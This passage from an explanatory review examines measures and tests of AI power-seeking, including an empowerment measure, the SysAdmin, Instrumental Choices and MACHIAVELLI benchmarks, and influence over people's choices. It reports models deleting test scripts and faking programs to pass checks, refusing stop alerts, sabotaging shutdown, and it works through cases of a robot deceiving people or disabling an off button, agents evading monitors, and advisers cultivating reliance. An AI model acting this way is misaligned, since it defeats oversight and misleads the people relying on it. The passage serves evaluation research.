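Each V is her chance of attaining one of the goals. The exponent ζ (zeta), which Heitzig and Potham usually set to 2, is greater than 1, so goals she can attain reliably count for more. If she can attain any one of four goals for certain, her power is 2 bits. If she has a 50% chance of attaining each, each adds 0.25 to the sum, and her power is 0 bits. In the 2026 paper, they prove that seven axioms require this form. One is that equally attainable goals count equally, whatever they are. Another is that moving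 some chance of success from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases a person's power. Both are value judgments, and a reader who rejects either has no reason to accept the formula.

Because the model allows for mistakes, the robot limits how many options it offers. If each option serves a different goal, the best number by this measure is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person chooses what she wants. With β at 3 and ζ at 2, the robot would offer her about 19 options, and she would pick the one she wanted only about 53% of the time. Many people would prefer a shorter menu with fewer mistakes.

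People's mistakes also give the robot a reason to ask for confirmation before it obeys. If a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and is quite patient, the robot in the 2025 version asks her twice to confirm it. In the 2026 version it asks only once, because that version treats the extra delay as a loss to her.

### One person's power at another's expense

An assistant that increases one person's empowerment may reduce someone else's. Suppose Anna and Ben work in an office with four meeting rooms, and each needs one. If Anna's assistant reserves all four so that she can decide later, she has 2 bits of empowerment over where she meets. Ben has 0, because he gets no room whatever he does. If each of them could choose between two rooms, each would have 1 bit. An assistant that maximizes only Anna's empowerment will reserve all four. Adding their bits together doesn't solve the problem,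 because the total is 2 either way.

Heitzig and Potham avoid this by making the robot strongly averse to inequality. In the simplest version of their formula, the robot converts each person's power into an effective number of options, divides one by that number, and tries to minimize the sum over all people. If Anna has four options and Ben has one, the sum is 1/4 + 1, or 1.25. If each has two, it is 1/2 + 1/2, or 1, so the robot prefers the equal split. If both start with two options, no benefit to Anna can justify reducing Ben to one, because his term alone would then equal the current total of 1, and Anna's would add to it.

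This protection is weaker in a larger group. With three people who have two options each, the sum is 1.5. If Ben drops to one option while each of the others rises above four, the sum falls below 1.5, and the robot will sacrifice Ben's last choice. Heitzig and Potham include a parameter, ξ (xi), that makes the robot more averse to inequality. By their formula, protecting one person's last binary choice against any gains to a million others would require ξ to be about 20, but they set it to 1 in their experiment. At 20, though, the robot would give almost no weight to anyone except the least powerful, so setting ξ is a political decision about how much the majority may gain at one person's expense.

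Finally, the robot adds up the scores over time, giving later ones less weight and favoring steady power over sharp rises and falls. It usually takes the action with the best total but sometimes takes others. Heitzig and Potham included this variation because their measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and a robot that fully maximized the measure might do great damage to those aspects.

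The 2025 version was tested in a small grid world with one robot and one simulated human. A locked door stood between the human and her goal, and only the robot could open it. The robot treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. Its only reward for these steps came from the increase in her power.

The experiment is a proof of concept, since its five runs differed only in their random starting points, there was nobody else whose power the robot could reduce, and opening the door was good for nearly every goal on the list. It shows that a robot can learn from the measure, but it does not test the parts of the measure that deal with conflicts between people.

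### What the robot might do to raise the score

Heitzig and Potham worked through small examples on paper and found several side effects. One is that the robot might mislead people about each other. Suppose two people must each decide whether to cooperate. If both do, each has a three-in-four chance of attaining their goal. If only one does, the other is certain to succeed and the cooperator has a one-in-three chance. If neither does, each has a one-in-six chance. A person who expects the other to refuse should therefore cooperate, and one who expects cooperation should refuse. If their expectations are correct, one will cooperate and the other won't. But if the robot can make each falsely believe that the other will refuse, both will cooperate.

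With the grid world's settings, and ignoring the small adjustment for steadiness over time, the sum the robot tries to minimize is 10 when the two people's beliefs are correct and about 3.6 when both are wrong, so the robot has a strong reason to deceive them. The deception could be defended because it raises their average chance of success from 67% to 75%, but one of them was certain to succeed without it, and neither agreed to it. On the three-dimensional conception, shaping their beliefs is an exercise of power over them, yet the measure counts the result as an increase in their power.

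The robot's power can also grow alongside people's. In another example, the robot opens a series of boxes full of switches that each control some part of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches in each box. The robot hands over the switches with readable labels and keeps the rest, because handing over switches that nobody can use would only delay the next box. Each box therefore increases people's power, but increases the robot's more. The robot will use its own switches if it has to in order to reach the next box. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this is a problem when people are also gaining power. An evaluator who measured only people's power would miss the growing gap, which would matter a great deal if the robot later developed a fault.

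The measure can give the robot a reason to resist being switched off. If people can do more with its help, destroying it would permanently reduce their power. In most cases, the robot would therefore disable a button that destroys it but leave a pause button working. In one calculation, a person has the equivalent of 100 options with the robot's help, and the robot disables the pause button as well only if she would have about one option without the robot. So the people who depend on the robot most could not stop it, although they would also have the most to fear if it went wrong.

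Heitzig and Potham suggest discouraging deception by penalizing differences between what people believe about each other and what they will do. To reduce dependence, the robot could assume that there is always a small chance that it will break down and start acting at random, or even against people's power. These changes address the problems they know about, and they also call for independent attempts to find others. The 2026 paper notes that they have not yet studied how people can affect one another's power.

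### What bits leave out

Neither empowerment nor Heitzig and Potham's measure depends on how much the outcomes matter. A system that chooses among a thousand colour schemes for a hospital's website has almost 10 bits of empowerment, while one that controls the ventilators has 1 bit. Similarly, Song and colleagues note that one strong job offer can be worth more in a salary negotiation than several poor ones. Heitzig and Potham discuss giving more weight to more plausible goals, but choosing those weights requires the judgment that a measure without goals was supposed to avoid.

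Heitzig and Potham's formula, like POWER, also leaves out changes to a person's goals, as the career adviser example shows. Suppose the woman has three possible goals. If she tries, she has a 10% chance of winning a council seat and a 60% chance of getting a promotion, and she is certain to get a quiet life. With ζ at 2, the sum is 0.01 + 0.36 + 1, and her power is about 0.45 bits. The year of conversations changes which goal she has but none of these chances, so her power is still about 0.45 bits afterwards.

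The measure could even record the year as a large gain. Suppose the adviser also helps her at work, which raises her chance of promotion to 90%, and persuades her to miss the deadline for candidates, which reduces her chance of the seat from 10% to zero. Her power rises to about 0.86 bits. Losing her chance of the seat lowers it by less than 0.01 bits, because the measure squares probabilities and the square of 10% is only 1%. People often care most about goals they are unlikely to attain, but taking those goals away barely lowers their power by this measure.

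Effective empowerment, by contrast, would fall to 0 if the woman used to hesitate between campaigning and working late and now always works late, because her choice no longer varies. It would also fall to 0 if she had made up her mind without the adviser. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator could treat the adviser's messages as the actions and what the woman wants as the later state. If the adviser could reliably lead her to want either the seat or the promotion, it would have 1 bit of empowerment over what she wants. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not capture influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions. Records of web pages and typed commands would not show what the woman wants, so somebody would have to ask her before and after the conversations.

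## Testing whether AI systems seek power

An evaluator may know that an AI system could switch off a hospital's ventilators but not whether it would. To measure a system's propensity to seek power, researchers put it in a situation where it could gain power and count how often it does. They cannot derive this frequency from the power-seeking theorems. They also need a rule for what counts as power-seeking, and the rules in use differ so much that the same behavior can fail one test and pass another.

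### Power as a total in text games

Alexander Pan and colleagues released an early test, MACHIAVELLI, in 2023. It consists of 134 text-based games with more than 572,000 scenes. In each scene, the player reads a description and picks an action from a list. Labels record how many points each action earns, whether it involves wrongs such as theft or deception, and how much power it brings. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the test and uses it to compare ways of controlling agents.

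Power here means the ability to influence the state of the world. It has four sources: physical energy in watts, money, influence on other characters' well-being, and social influence. An agent's score is the total over a game, averaged over several playthroughs:

Power = (1/k) × Σ (physical + money + well-being + social)

Here k is the number of playthroughs, and the sum runs over all of them. Watts and money have no common unit, but the results are easier to read if an agent that picks actions at random scores 100.

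Mujtaba and colleagues used ten of the games. They trained one agent by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with game points as the reward. It earned about 30 points, compared with 12 for random choice, and its power score was 164. So an agent that learned to win points in these games also gained power. This is weaker evidence of power-seeking than it looks, because winning may require power. A player who has to raise an army to win gets the same power score as one who raises an army for no reason.

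The power score also depends on skill. An agent built on LLaMA 2 7B, a small language model, had a power score of 101 but earned only 13 points. It was probably too poor a player to gain much power even if it was inclined to, so its power score may not show whether it had that inclination.

Researchers have also used the games to try to make agents behave better. Pan and colleagues built an "artificial conscience", which lowers the value an agent gives to harmful actions during training. In the ten games, an agent with this conscience had a power score of 106 and earned only 7% fewer points than the agent without it. Mujtaba and colleagues instead adjust an agent after training. A separate model, called a classifier, estimates which of the available actions would bring power or do harm, and a setting α (alpha) determines how much its estimates count:

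π(a) = (1 − α) × P_agent(a) + α × P_classifier(a)

Suppose the agent has an 80% probability of robbing a merchant, and the classifier assigns robbery a probability of 10%. With α at 0.5, the agent's probability falls to 45%. In the experiments, this setting reduced the power score to about 96 on average, but it also reduced the agent's points by nearly half. The advantage of this method is that users can choose which kinds of conduct to discourage without retraining the agent. They can also use it to encourage conduct that training had discouraged, so a low power score applies only to an agent with particular settings.

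### SysAdmin and what a task needs

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) defines power-seeking as trying to gain resources, escape oversight or resist shutdown more than the assigned tasks require. Under this definition, an AI administrator can use full control of a server without seeking power if the job requires it, but secretly keeping that control afterwards would count as power-seeking.

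They sort power-seeking into five categories.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Self-preservation | The model adds its own login key to a server so that it can return later |
| Increased autonomy | It gives itself full control while creating an account for somebody else |
| Resource acquisition | It diverts computing time from other programs |
| Environment modification | It disables security monitoring and calls this an optimization |
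| Strategic concealment | It deletes the history of its commands |

Each of the seven models tested worked as the administrator of an isolated Linux computer. In each run, it did ten tasks in a row within one conversation, such as finding and stopping the program that used the most processor time. It had up to 25 turns per task, and at each turn it wrote a command and its reasons for it. It could also see the results of automatic tests of its work.

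The instructions differed across four conditions. The baseline contained no threat or warning. The second condition added a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests. The third instead added a warning that reviewers would look for shortcuts, and the fourth included both. Ten runs per model in each condition gave a total of 2,800 tasks.

Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the records and flagged 51 tasks as power-seeking, or 1.8%. Human annotators reviewed all 51 and rejected 11. Azarm and colleagues then corrected the judge's rate with this formula:

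θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here θ (theta) is the corrected rate, p is the share of all tasks that the judge flagged, q₀ is the share of harmless tasks that it did not flag, and q₁ is the share of power-seeking tasks that it flagged. With q₀ estimated at 0.996 and q₁ at 1, the corrected rate is 1.4% overall. Rates for individual models ranged from 0% for Grok-4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no other model exceeded 1.6%.

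Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore accounts for more than half of the corrected total, and Azarm and colleagues think much of its conduct came from hallucination, in which a model makes things up. The instructions listed the names of all ten tasks. After finishing one, Gemini sometimes guessed what a later task involved and began it without being asked. This met the definition because Gemini did more than its task needed, but an innocent mistake can meet it too. The other six models averaged a rate of about 0.7%.

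The models sought power more often when they struggled. The rate was 8.7% in tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% in tasks that took five or fewer. Grok-4 Fast showed no power-seeking in the tests, perhaps partly because it usually abandoned hard tasks after four or five turns. It completed at most 43% of its tasks in any condition.

### What the positive control shows

To check that the judge would detect the behaviour, Azarm and colleagues also ran a positive control in which they told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges, work beyond its assigned tasks and carry on despite signals to stop. The judge flagged all 40 runs, and human evaluators agreed.

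This shows that the judge can detect blatant power-seeking, but gives little evidence about subtler cases. The judge reads a model's instructions along with its commands, so it had probably seen the order to seek power. A model that follows such an order also has no reason to hide what it is doing.

Moreover, the control result is a count of runs, while the main result is a count of tasks. If a run contains ten power-seeking tasks, a judge that detects each one only half the time will still flag 99.9% of such runs. A spontaneous case might consist of one unneeded permission in one task. Researchers could plant mild examples in ordinary records to measure how many such cases the judge misses.

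### Commoner failures that the score leaves out

The models did worse on specification gaming, which means passing a test without doing the work it is supposed to check. After 15 turns of trying to set up a server, GPT-5.2 deleted the script that would have tested it. GPT-5 Mini could not build a database program, so it wrote a fake one that gave the answers the tests expected. Deleting a test script looks like evading oversight, which is part of the definition of power-seeking. But the judge had to assign each action to a single category, and it counted the deletion as specification gaming.

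Some models also refused to stop when told to. During some runs, the researchers sent a security alert that told the model to abandon its task and included a code mentioned in its original instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. The definition covers resistance to termination, and Azarm and colleagues call GPT-5.2's refusals a signal of self-preservation. Yet they classify all such refusals separately, as "resistance to goal modification", and exclude them from the power-seeking scores. If they had included them, Opus 4.6 would look far worse than it does at its corrected rate of 1%.

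The refusals may also have been sensible. Opus 4.6 argued that the alert had arrived as an ordinary user message and that an attacker could have copied the code. Azarm and colleagues find this reasoning strange because they had no way to send Claude models a system message mid-conversation. But the model may not have known that, and a careful human administrator might also have asked for better proof.

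### Conduct and motive

A test can classify a system by its conduct or by its motive, and SysAdmin does some of both. Azarm and colleagues wanted the judge to flag actions that went beyond the task, whether or not the model stated an intention. But in one run under threat of termination, Opus 4.6 noted in its reasoning that it had passed 69% of the tests and considered repairing earlier tasks to get above 70%. The judge gave it 0.5 out of 1 for self-preservation, although the model never acted on the idea. In another run the model did go back to an earlier task, and the judge gave it 0.8 because its motive was to avoid termination. The judge might not have flagged the same repair if the model had made it for the customer's sake.

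*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) scores a model's actions without relying on its stated reasons, which may not reflect how it reached its decision. The paper introduces seven office tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, a team's cloud budget is running out, and the agent can take credits from another team without the required approval. In another, the agent can save a training run by disabling the controls that would shut the run down. A program then checks the computer's state to determine whether the agent took the shortcut.

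Ten models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 attempts, or 5.1%. This figure covers eight versions of each task, including two in which the rules allowed the shortcut, so it is not the rate at which models broke the rules. It also can't be compared with SysAdmin's rates, because the researchers put a temptation in every task.

When the researchers blocked the official procedure, leaving the shortcut as the only way to complete the task, the rate of shortcut use was 15.7 percentage points higher than in the baseline version. Telling the agents that success was critical had no comparable effect. These results suggest that many of the agents took the shortcut to finish the task, and give little reason to think they wanted money or control for later use.

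Tests by conduct and tests by motive can classify the same event differently. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The break-in would probably count as power-seeking under a test by conduct, but it might count as cheating under a test by motive, since METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how an evaluation's scorer worked.

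Conduct is easier to observe than motive, and it determines the immediate harm, but motive matters more for predicting what a system will do next. An agent that takes another team's credits to meet a deadline may stop once it has met it, but one that wants credits for their own sake has no obvious reason to stop. An evaluator should therefore report conduct first and treat any claim about motive as a separate finding, with its own evidence.

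### Asking models what they want

Asking a model about power takes less work than building a computer system that it could misuse. *Cortex* (2026), a paper on storing information in a model's parameters, includes a scale from 1 to 4 for scoring a model's answers to such questions. A judge gives 1 to an answer that clearly rejects power and higher scores to stronger expressions of power-seeking. The judge looks for a desire to become more powerful and for any acknowledgement that power to influence people or important decisions is valuable. A model that correctly explained instrumental convergence might therefore get a higher score even if it had no desire for power.

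Models' answers also depend on the task they are doing when the question comes up. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of outcomes, either with no setting or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The 50 outcomes included an AI system gaining computer chips, gaining internet access and stopping its own shutdown. Each model made 122,500 choices, from which the researchers calculated how strongly it preferred each outcome in each setting.

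The broad order of preferences was stable. Rankings in different settings had an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But about 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings, and some of these changes concerned power. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, for six of seven world regions it ranked preventing modification of the AI above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three settings. An evaluator who used only school essays would have reported an alarming result that did not appear in news articles.

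Differences in wording probably don't explain such shifts. In a related experiment on preferences between countries, Trhlik and colleagues found significant differences in 37% of comparisons between settings for one model, but in only 10% when they reworded the question. They did not establish whether the setting changes a model's preferences or only its prediction of what the user expects. A video script, for example, is meant for someone else to read aloud, so the preferences in it may belong to an imagined presenter.

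Developers also report their models' stated preferences in system cards, the documents they publish about those models. According to Trhlik and colleagues, Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model's choices between pairs of options shifted substantially depending on who asked and how. That test covered a narrow scenario about the model's welfare and did not measure how often the model seeks power.

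*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines power-seeking much as Carlsmith does and measures it both explicitly and implicitly. The explicit measure is the share of answers that favour power across 1,000 multiple-choice questions about situations with no obvious task to complete. For the implicit measure, a model plays an agent and writes plans for a task under growing pressure. It scores higher if its plans involve gathering resources or empowering itself, especially if they do so early and without much prompting.

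The implicit measure is closer to the behavior predicted by the risk argument, because it tests for power-seeking as a means to another goal. But it only tests written plans, and a good plan for a large project may well involve gathering resources. Huang and colleagues also average the two measures, which hides a difference that an evaluator would want to know about. A model that scores 0.6 on the questions and 0 on the plans gets 0.3, and so does one with the reverse scores. The second model's answers show no interest in power, but its plans include acquiring it.

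Power-seeking is one of five aspects of what Huang and colleagues call misaligned motive, alongside self-preservation, curiosity, favouring AI over humans, and flattery of users. They average the five and multiply the result by scores for harmful capability and for evading monitors:

Loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion

Across 13 models, this score had a correlation of 0.84 with the rate at which the models did something dangerous without being caught in 400 simulated scenarios. This is encouraging for the framework as a whole, but it doesn't show that the power-seeking measure predicts anything by itself. Each scenario was also built to combine aspects that the framework measures, and some of the instructions pushed models towards the dangerous act. For example, one told the model to store attack software in a hidden folder. Obeying that instruction is dangerous, but it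 is poor evidence that the model seeks power on its own.

### How the rates can mislead

Unclear task requirements can make obedience look like power-seeking, or the reverse. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues discuss earlier studies in which models often sabotaged their own shutdown while solving simple maths problems. A later analysis attributed much of this to ambiguous instructions. Similarly, a worker told to finish a report and also to let the cleaners turn off the computers at six may not know which instruction comes first. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues therefore state the official procedure clearly in most versions of their tasks and make it vague in one, to measure the effect of vagueness.

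When the behaviour is rare, a judge that wrongly flags even a small share of harmless tasks can badly distort the result. SysAdmin's judge wrongly flagged only 0.4% of harmless tasks, but there were so many of these tasks that the mistakes made up more than a fifth of its flags. Azarm and colleagues had already rewritten the judge's instructions because it flagged too much. They also told it to ignore unnecessary use of administrator rights where that is standard practice. This exemption is reasonable, but each exemption lowers the measured rate, and some real power-seeking might begin this way.

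The judge may also have missed cases. The human annotators first checked 51 of the 2,749 tasks it had not flagged, then some more, and agreed with it every time. Azarm and colleagues assumed that the rest were harmless. But finding no mistakes in 51 checks is statistically compatible with power-seeking in up to about 6% of the unflagged tasks. If even 1% of the unflagged tasks involved power-seeking, there would be another 27 cases, and the overall rate would rise from 1.4% to about 2.4%.

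Models may behave differently when they know they are being tested. Azarm and colleagues made their computer system realistic and searched the models' reasoning for signs of awareness, but a model can recognize a test without writing that it has. Huang and colleagues found that recognition is common. When they asked models to identify their stage of development or find a monitoring program, the average score was 0.71 out of 1. Awareness could bias the results in either direction, since a model might behave better under observation or treat an obviously artificial scenario as a game. One check is to run the same task twice, telling the model once that it is a test and once that it is real work, and compare the rates of power-seeking.

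Detecting rare behaviour also requires very large samples. Grok-4 Fast had no confirmed cases of power-seeking in 400 tasks. These tasks were not independent, because those in the same run shared a conversation. Counted by run, the result is compatible with power-seeking in up to about 7% of the 40 runs. Even if all 400 tasks had been independent, the result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.7% of tasks. Researchers would need to watch about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in 10,000.

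Small numbers make comparisons unreliable too. In SysAdmin, the judge flagged 14 tasks in the baseline condition and seven under the threat of termination alone. That difference could easily be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that threats make models behave better.

Repeating the same tasks more times would not solve the problem. Every SysAdmin run used the same ten tasks in the same order, so the 2,800 results cover only ten kinds of work. In *Instrumental Choices*, three of the seven tasks produced about 85% of the cases. The rate was about 10% in those three and just over 1% in the other four. If the researchers had chosen only tasks like the other four, the models would have appeared much safer.

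### Influence over what people want

None of SysAdmin's five categories covers influence over what people want. Its examples all concern computers, permissions, money and records. The career adviser that drew its user away from the town council gained no access or resources, deleted nothing and did not resist shutdown. If it also didn't lie to her, SysAdmin's judge would have nothing obvious to flag.

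The other tests are closer to the adviser's case but don't cover it. The scale in *Cortex* covers the desire to influence people, but only as a model expresses it in an answer, and the adviser may have changed the woman's mind without ever saying that it valued influence. Huang and colleagues test persuasion by having one AI agent argue for a false claim or a harmful request and recording whether another AI agent gives in. No human takes part, and they count successful persuasion as a way of evading monitors, separately from power-seeking. Their test also leaves out changes like the woman's new ambition, which is neither a false belief nor a harmful request.

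This gap matters even if the only worry is AI systems escaping human control. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that an agent with a settled goal has reason to make people less likely to override it, and could do so through influence, without harming anyone. A goal of human welfare would not necessarily prevent this. If ten people in a population of a million hold the power to override the agent, making those ten somewhat worse off hardly reduces total welfare. Clark's argument is theoretical and does not apply to an agent that is unsure of its goal or values being corrected. But if the ten stopped wanting to intervene, the agent would never need to resist shutdown, and SysAdmin would record no self-preservation. To detect this, an evaluator would have to compare what people wanted before and after they interacted with the system, which is closer to what tests of manipulation and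 of support for user agency try to do.

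## Measuring influence over decisions and over the options considered

None of these tests of power-seeking measures whether an AI system changed anyone's decision. Political scientists have tried to measure that kind of influence since the 1950s, first by studying who gets their way when decisions are made and later by studying why some issues never come up for decision. Both their methods and the objections to those methods can be applied to AI systems.

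### Dahl's difference in probabilities

Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), turned his definition of power into a number. A's power over B is the difference that A's action makes to the probability of B's action. A later article, *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, restates the measure with two conditional probabilities:

M = P(B does x | A does w) − P(B does x | A does not do w)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose 200 purchasing officers each read the same file and choose a firm to supply school meals. A random half of them also see an AI system's recommendation of one firm, Hill. If 70 of the 100 officers who see the recommendation choose Hill, and 20 of the other 100 do, then M is 0.70 − 0.20, or 0.50. Measuring only how often officers followed the recommendation would give 70%, which includes officers who would have chosen Hill anyway.

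Without the random assignment, it is easy to mistake agreement for power. Dahl met this problem when he compared American senators by how much more often the Senate passed a measure if they supported it. A senator who always guessed the majority's view and voted with it would rank highest, although he had influenced nobody. An AI adviser that has learned to recommend whatever its user already favours would likewise seem powerful. Random assignment solves this problem but creates a smaller one. If 95% of officers would choose Hill without advice, a recommendation of Hill can't score more than 0.05, however persuasive the system is. To find out how much the system could change their choices, the evaluator would have to let it recommend a firm they would normally reject.

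Anticipated reactions cause the opposite error by making real power look like none. Suppose the AI system also queries any contract that costs more than last year's. The officers dislike answering its queries, so they stop choosing more expensive firms, and the system has nothing to query. Their choices are then the same whether the system is active or silent that week, so M is 0. The comparison fails because the officers still anticipate the system's queries in weeks when it is silent. A better baseline would be officers in towns that have never had the system.

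The formula also gives equal weight to decisions with unequal stakes. An AI system with an M of 0.50 over a £2,000 contract for paper napkins moves £1,000 on average, while one with an M of 0.05 over a £2 million contract for meals moves £100,000. Weighting M by money ranks the second system higher, but it would not distinguish between two equally expensive menus if one of them endangered children with allergies. Dahl left researchers to decide which people and matters were comparable for their purposes, so they have to state what the decision was about when they report M.

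### Gary and East Chicago

A measure based on decisions detects no influence if no decision is made. In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), Matthew Crenson tried to explain one such case. Gary and East Chicago are neighbouring steel cities in Indiana, and in the 1940s their air was equally dirty. East Chicago passed a law to control air pollution in 1949, but Gary did not pass one until 1962.

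Crenson attributed much of the delay to U.S. Steel. The company had built Gary and dominated its economy, whereas several steel companies shared East Chicago. He found little evidence in his interviews that U.S. Steel had fought regulation. Its executives agreed with campaigners that dirty air was terrible, but did nothing to support or oppose a law. Crenson concluded that the company did not have to act because its reputation for power discouraged people in Gary from raising the issue. When the city did draft a law, largely because the state or federal government might otherwise step in, officials considered the company's likely views without the company having to state them. Crenson also analysed interviews from 51 American cities and found that air pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power.

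The inference assumes that without a dominant employer, Gary would have passed its law in 1949, as East Chicago did. The employer's estimated effect is therefore the 13 years between the two laws. Dahl's formula can't produce this estimate from events in Gary alone, because the company took no action there whose effect a researcher could measure.

Critics answered that the people of Gary may have preferred jobs to clean air. Residents of a town with one large employer have more to lose if it leaves, so they could reasonably have put up with smoke that East Chicago would not accept. If so, the delay reflected their own judgement rather than hidden power. Lukes, who admired the study, replied that people would generally rather not be poisoned, assuming that controlling pollution need not cause unemployment. Whether Crenson was right therefore depends partly on whether pollution controls would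 have led to job losses in the steel industry, and on what the residents believed about this. Gary also had a strong party organisation, which East Chicago lacked when it passed its law, and Crenson thought this difference important too. Comparing two cities can't establish which difference mattered. The larger sample helps, but it relies on industries' reputations for power, and people may call an industry powerful because nobody has challenged it.

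Crenson's comparison is still the right kind of evidence. To show that somebody kept an issue or option out of consideration, an investigator needs a reason to believe it would otherwise have come up. If it came up in a similar place, that is a fairly good reason.

### Counting the options

Influence over the options considered is easier to measure in AI systems than it was for Crenson in Gary, because researchers can often record each step by which a system narrows many possibilities to a short list. In *Towards Selection as Power*, De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026) call control over this process "selection power". It covers which options a system generates, which it shows, and how it orders and describes them. They are concerned about systems that obey every rule about actions but still steer people through the choices they offer.

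Suppose 20 firms are eligible to supply the school meals, eight of them local, and an AI system prepares a list for the purchasing officer. An evaluator could count the firms at each stage:

| Stage | All firms | Local firms |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible under the town's rules | 20 | 8 |
| Generated as candidates | 12 | 3 |
| Shown to the officer | 5 | 0 |

Five of the eight local firms were dropped before the system compared any candidates, and the other three were dropped afterwards. An evaluator who saw only the final list would not know either fact. A random draw of five firms from the 20 would leave out every local firm about 5% of the time, so one such list is only weak evidence against chance. Ten such lists in a row would rule out chance, but they would not show that the system was steering anyone, because the local firms might all be more expensive.

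The counts also don't show whether the omissions mattered. An evaluator could test this by putting a local firm back on a random half of the lists. If 30% of officers choose the firm when they see it, and nobody does when it is missing, then leaving it out changes about 30% of decisions. This is Dahl's formula with an omission as A's action. The same method can measure the effect of ranking. If a firm wins 35% of contracts when it is at the top of the list and 20% when it is at the bottom, its position changes its success rate by 15 percentage points.

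De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz instead propose a single number, the Selection Risk Index:

SRI = max over y of [P(y is shown) − 1/|S|]

Here y is an option, |S| is the number of options shown, and the maximum picks out the most favoured option. The formula doesn't support their interpretation of 0 as meaning that no option has an advantage. If a fair lottery picks 10 of 20 firms, each has a 0.5 chance of appearing, and the index is 0.5 − 0.1, or 0.4. If it picks 2 of 20, the index is 0.1 − 0.5, or −0.4. An evaluator should instead subtract the chance that a fair lottery would give each option, which is the number shown divided by the number eligible.

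The researchers used the index to test a design that prevents the AI system from selecting which options an officer sees. A fixed program generates the candidates, the AI system only scores and describes them, and a second program decides which to show, partly by lottery. The officer then sees arguments for and against each option, in random order. Across 15 simulated banking tasks, the index was 0.81 with every safeguard in place, meaning that the most favoured option appeared about four times in five. The index stayed between 0.79 and 0.83 when the researchers removed or altered safeguards, except in two versions so strict that they blocked every list.

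De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz argue that the design still prevents an AI system from guaranteeing a result. But an option may appear often because it is the best one, and the index can't distinguish this from manipulation. The tests didn't include an ordinary system in which the AI controls every stage, so they don't show how much selection power the design removes. The simulated attacks are more informative, because attempts to distort the spread of the scores succeeded 83% of the time, while attempts to influence the order of the options never did. This suggests that random ordering is an effective protection that is easy to implement.

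All of this counting requires a list of eligible options. Procurement rules supply one, but no such list exists for ways to spend a free evening. If the career adviser never suggests standing for the council, an evaluator needs another source for the missing option, such as what the woman wanted before, what similar people mention without prompting, or what other advisers suggest. Each source gives a different answer about what the adviser left out.

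### An adviser that can only talk

A trial or a count of options describes one moment, but people may come to rely on an adviser over months. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models this process. The adviser in the model can act on the world only through a person who is free to ignore it, a restriction some researchers have proposed to make powerful AI systems safe.

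The model is a Markov decision process with one extra quantity, ε (epsilon), the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. In each round, she does what the adviser's message directs with probability ε, and what she would have done anyway with probability 1 − ε. Oberman's example is a driver who at first checks the directions an assistant gives her, finds that they are usually right, and a year later can't reconstruct the route alone. Reliance changes from one round to the next as follows:

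next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η (eta) is how strongly the latest message builds reliance, for instance by flattering her, and δ (delta) is how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.1 and reliance doesn't fade, ε rises from 0 to 0.10, then 0.19, then 0.27. Each step is smaller because less independent behaviour remains. If δ is 0.05 instead, ε levels off at two-thirds.

Oberman measures the person's power by the value she can still guarantee, whatever the adviser says:

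W(x, ε) = max over her policies of [min over the adviser's messages of V]

V is the discounted total of what she valued at the start, and x is the state she is in. Suppose she chooses in each round between a hard task that she values at 1 and an easy one that she values at 0. Without the adviser, she would always do the hard task. If ε is 0.3 and the adviser recommends the easy task, she can guarantee only 0.7 per round. She could also guarantee only 0.7 if the adviser always encouraged her to do the hard task, because it could stop doing so. The measure therefore counts power that the adviser has but does not use, in line with Pettit's idea of non-domination. Oberman records what the adviser actually does in a separate index of loss, which gives credit to a helpful adviser.

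The adviser's power is its reachable deviation, which is how far the adviser could move events from the person's default course. Oberman calculates this as the largest difference the adviser can make to the probability of any event, with later events discounted. In the example, the adviser can raise the probability of the easy alternative from 0 to 0.3, so the deviation is 0.3. Dahl's formula gives the same number, and Oberman describes Dahl's definition as a prose version of this measure.

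Small deviations can add up to large losses. Suppose the person starts in a good state worth 1 per round, and the adviser tries to push her into a bad state that is worth nothing and that she can't leave. With ε fixed at 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.9, Oberman's formula implies that she loses about 31% of the total value she would have had without the adviser.

### Fifteen rounds and sixteen

In Oberman's model, whether an adviser would try to increase its user's reliance depends on how long the relationship lasts. The adviser's reward in each round is the user's approval. A fully helpful answer earns 1. A message that cultivates reliance is slightly less useful and earns 0.9, but it raises ε by 1% of the gap between ε and 1. Oberman assumes that people who rely on an adviser also rate it more highly, so a rise of 0.01 in ε adds 0.01 to the approval in every later round.

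With ε at 0 and a discount factor of 0.95, a cultivating message in the first round costs the adviser 0.1. In a session of 15 rounds, 14 rounds remain in which to recover the cost:

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097

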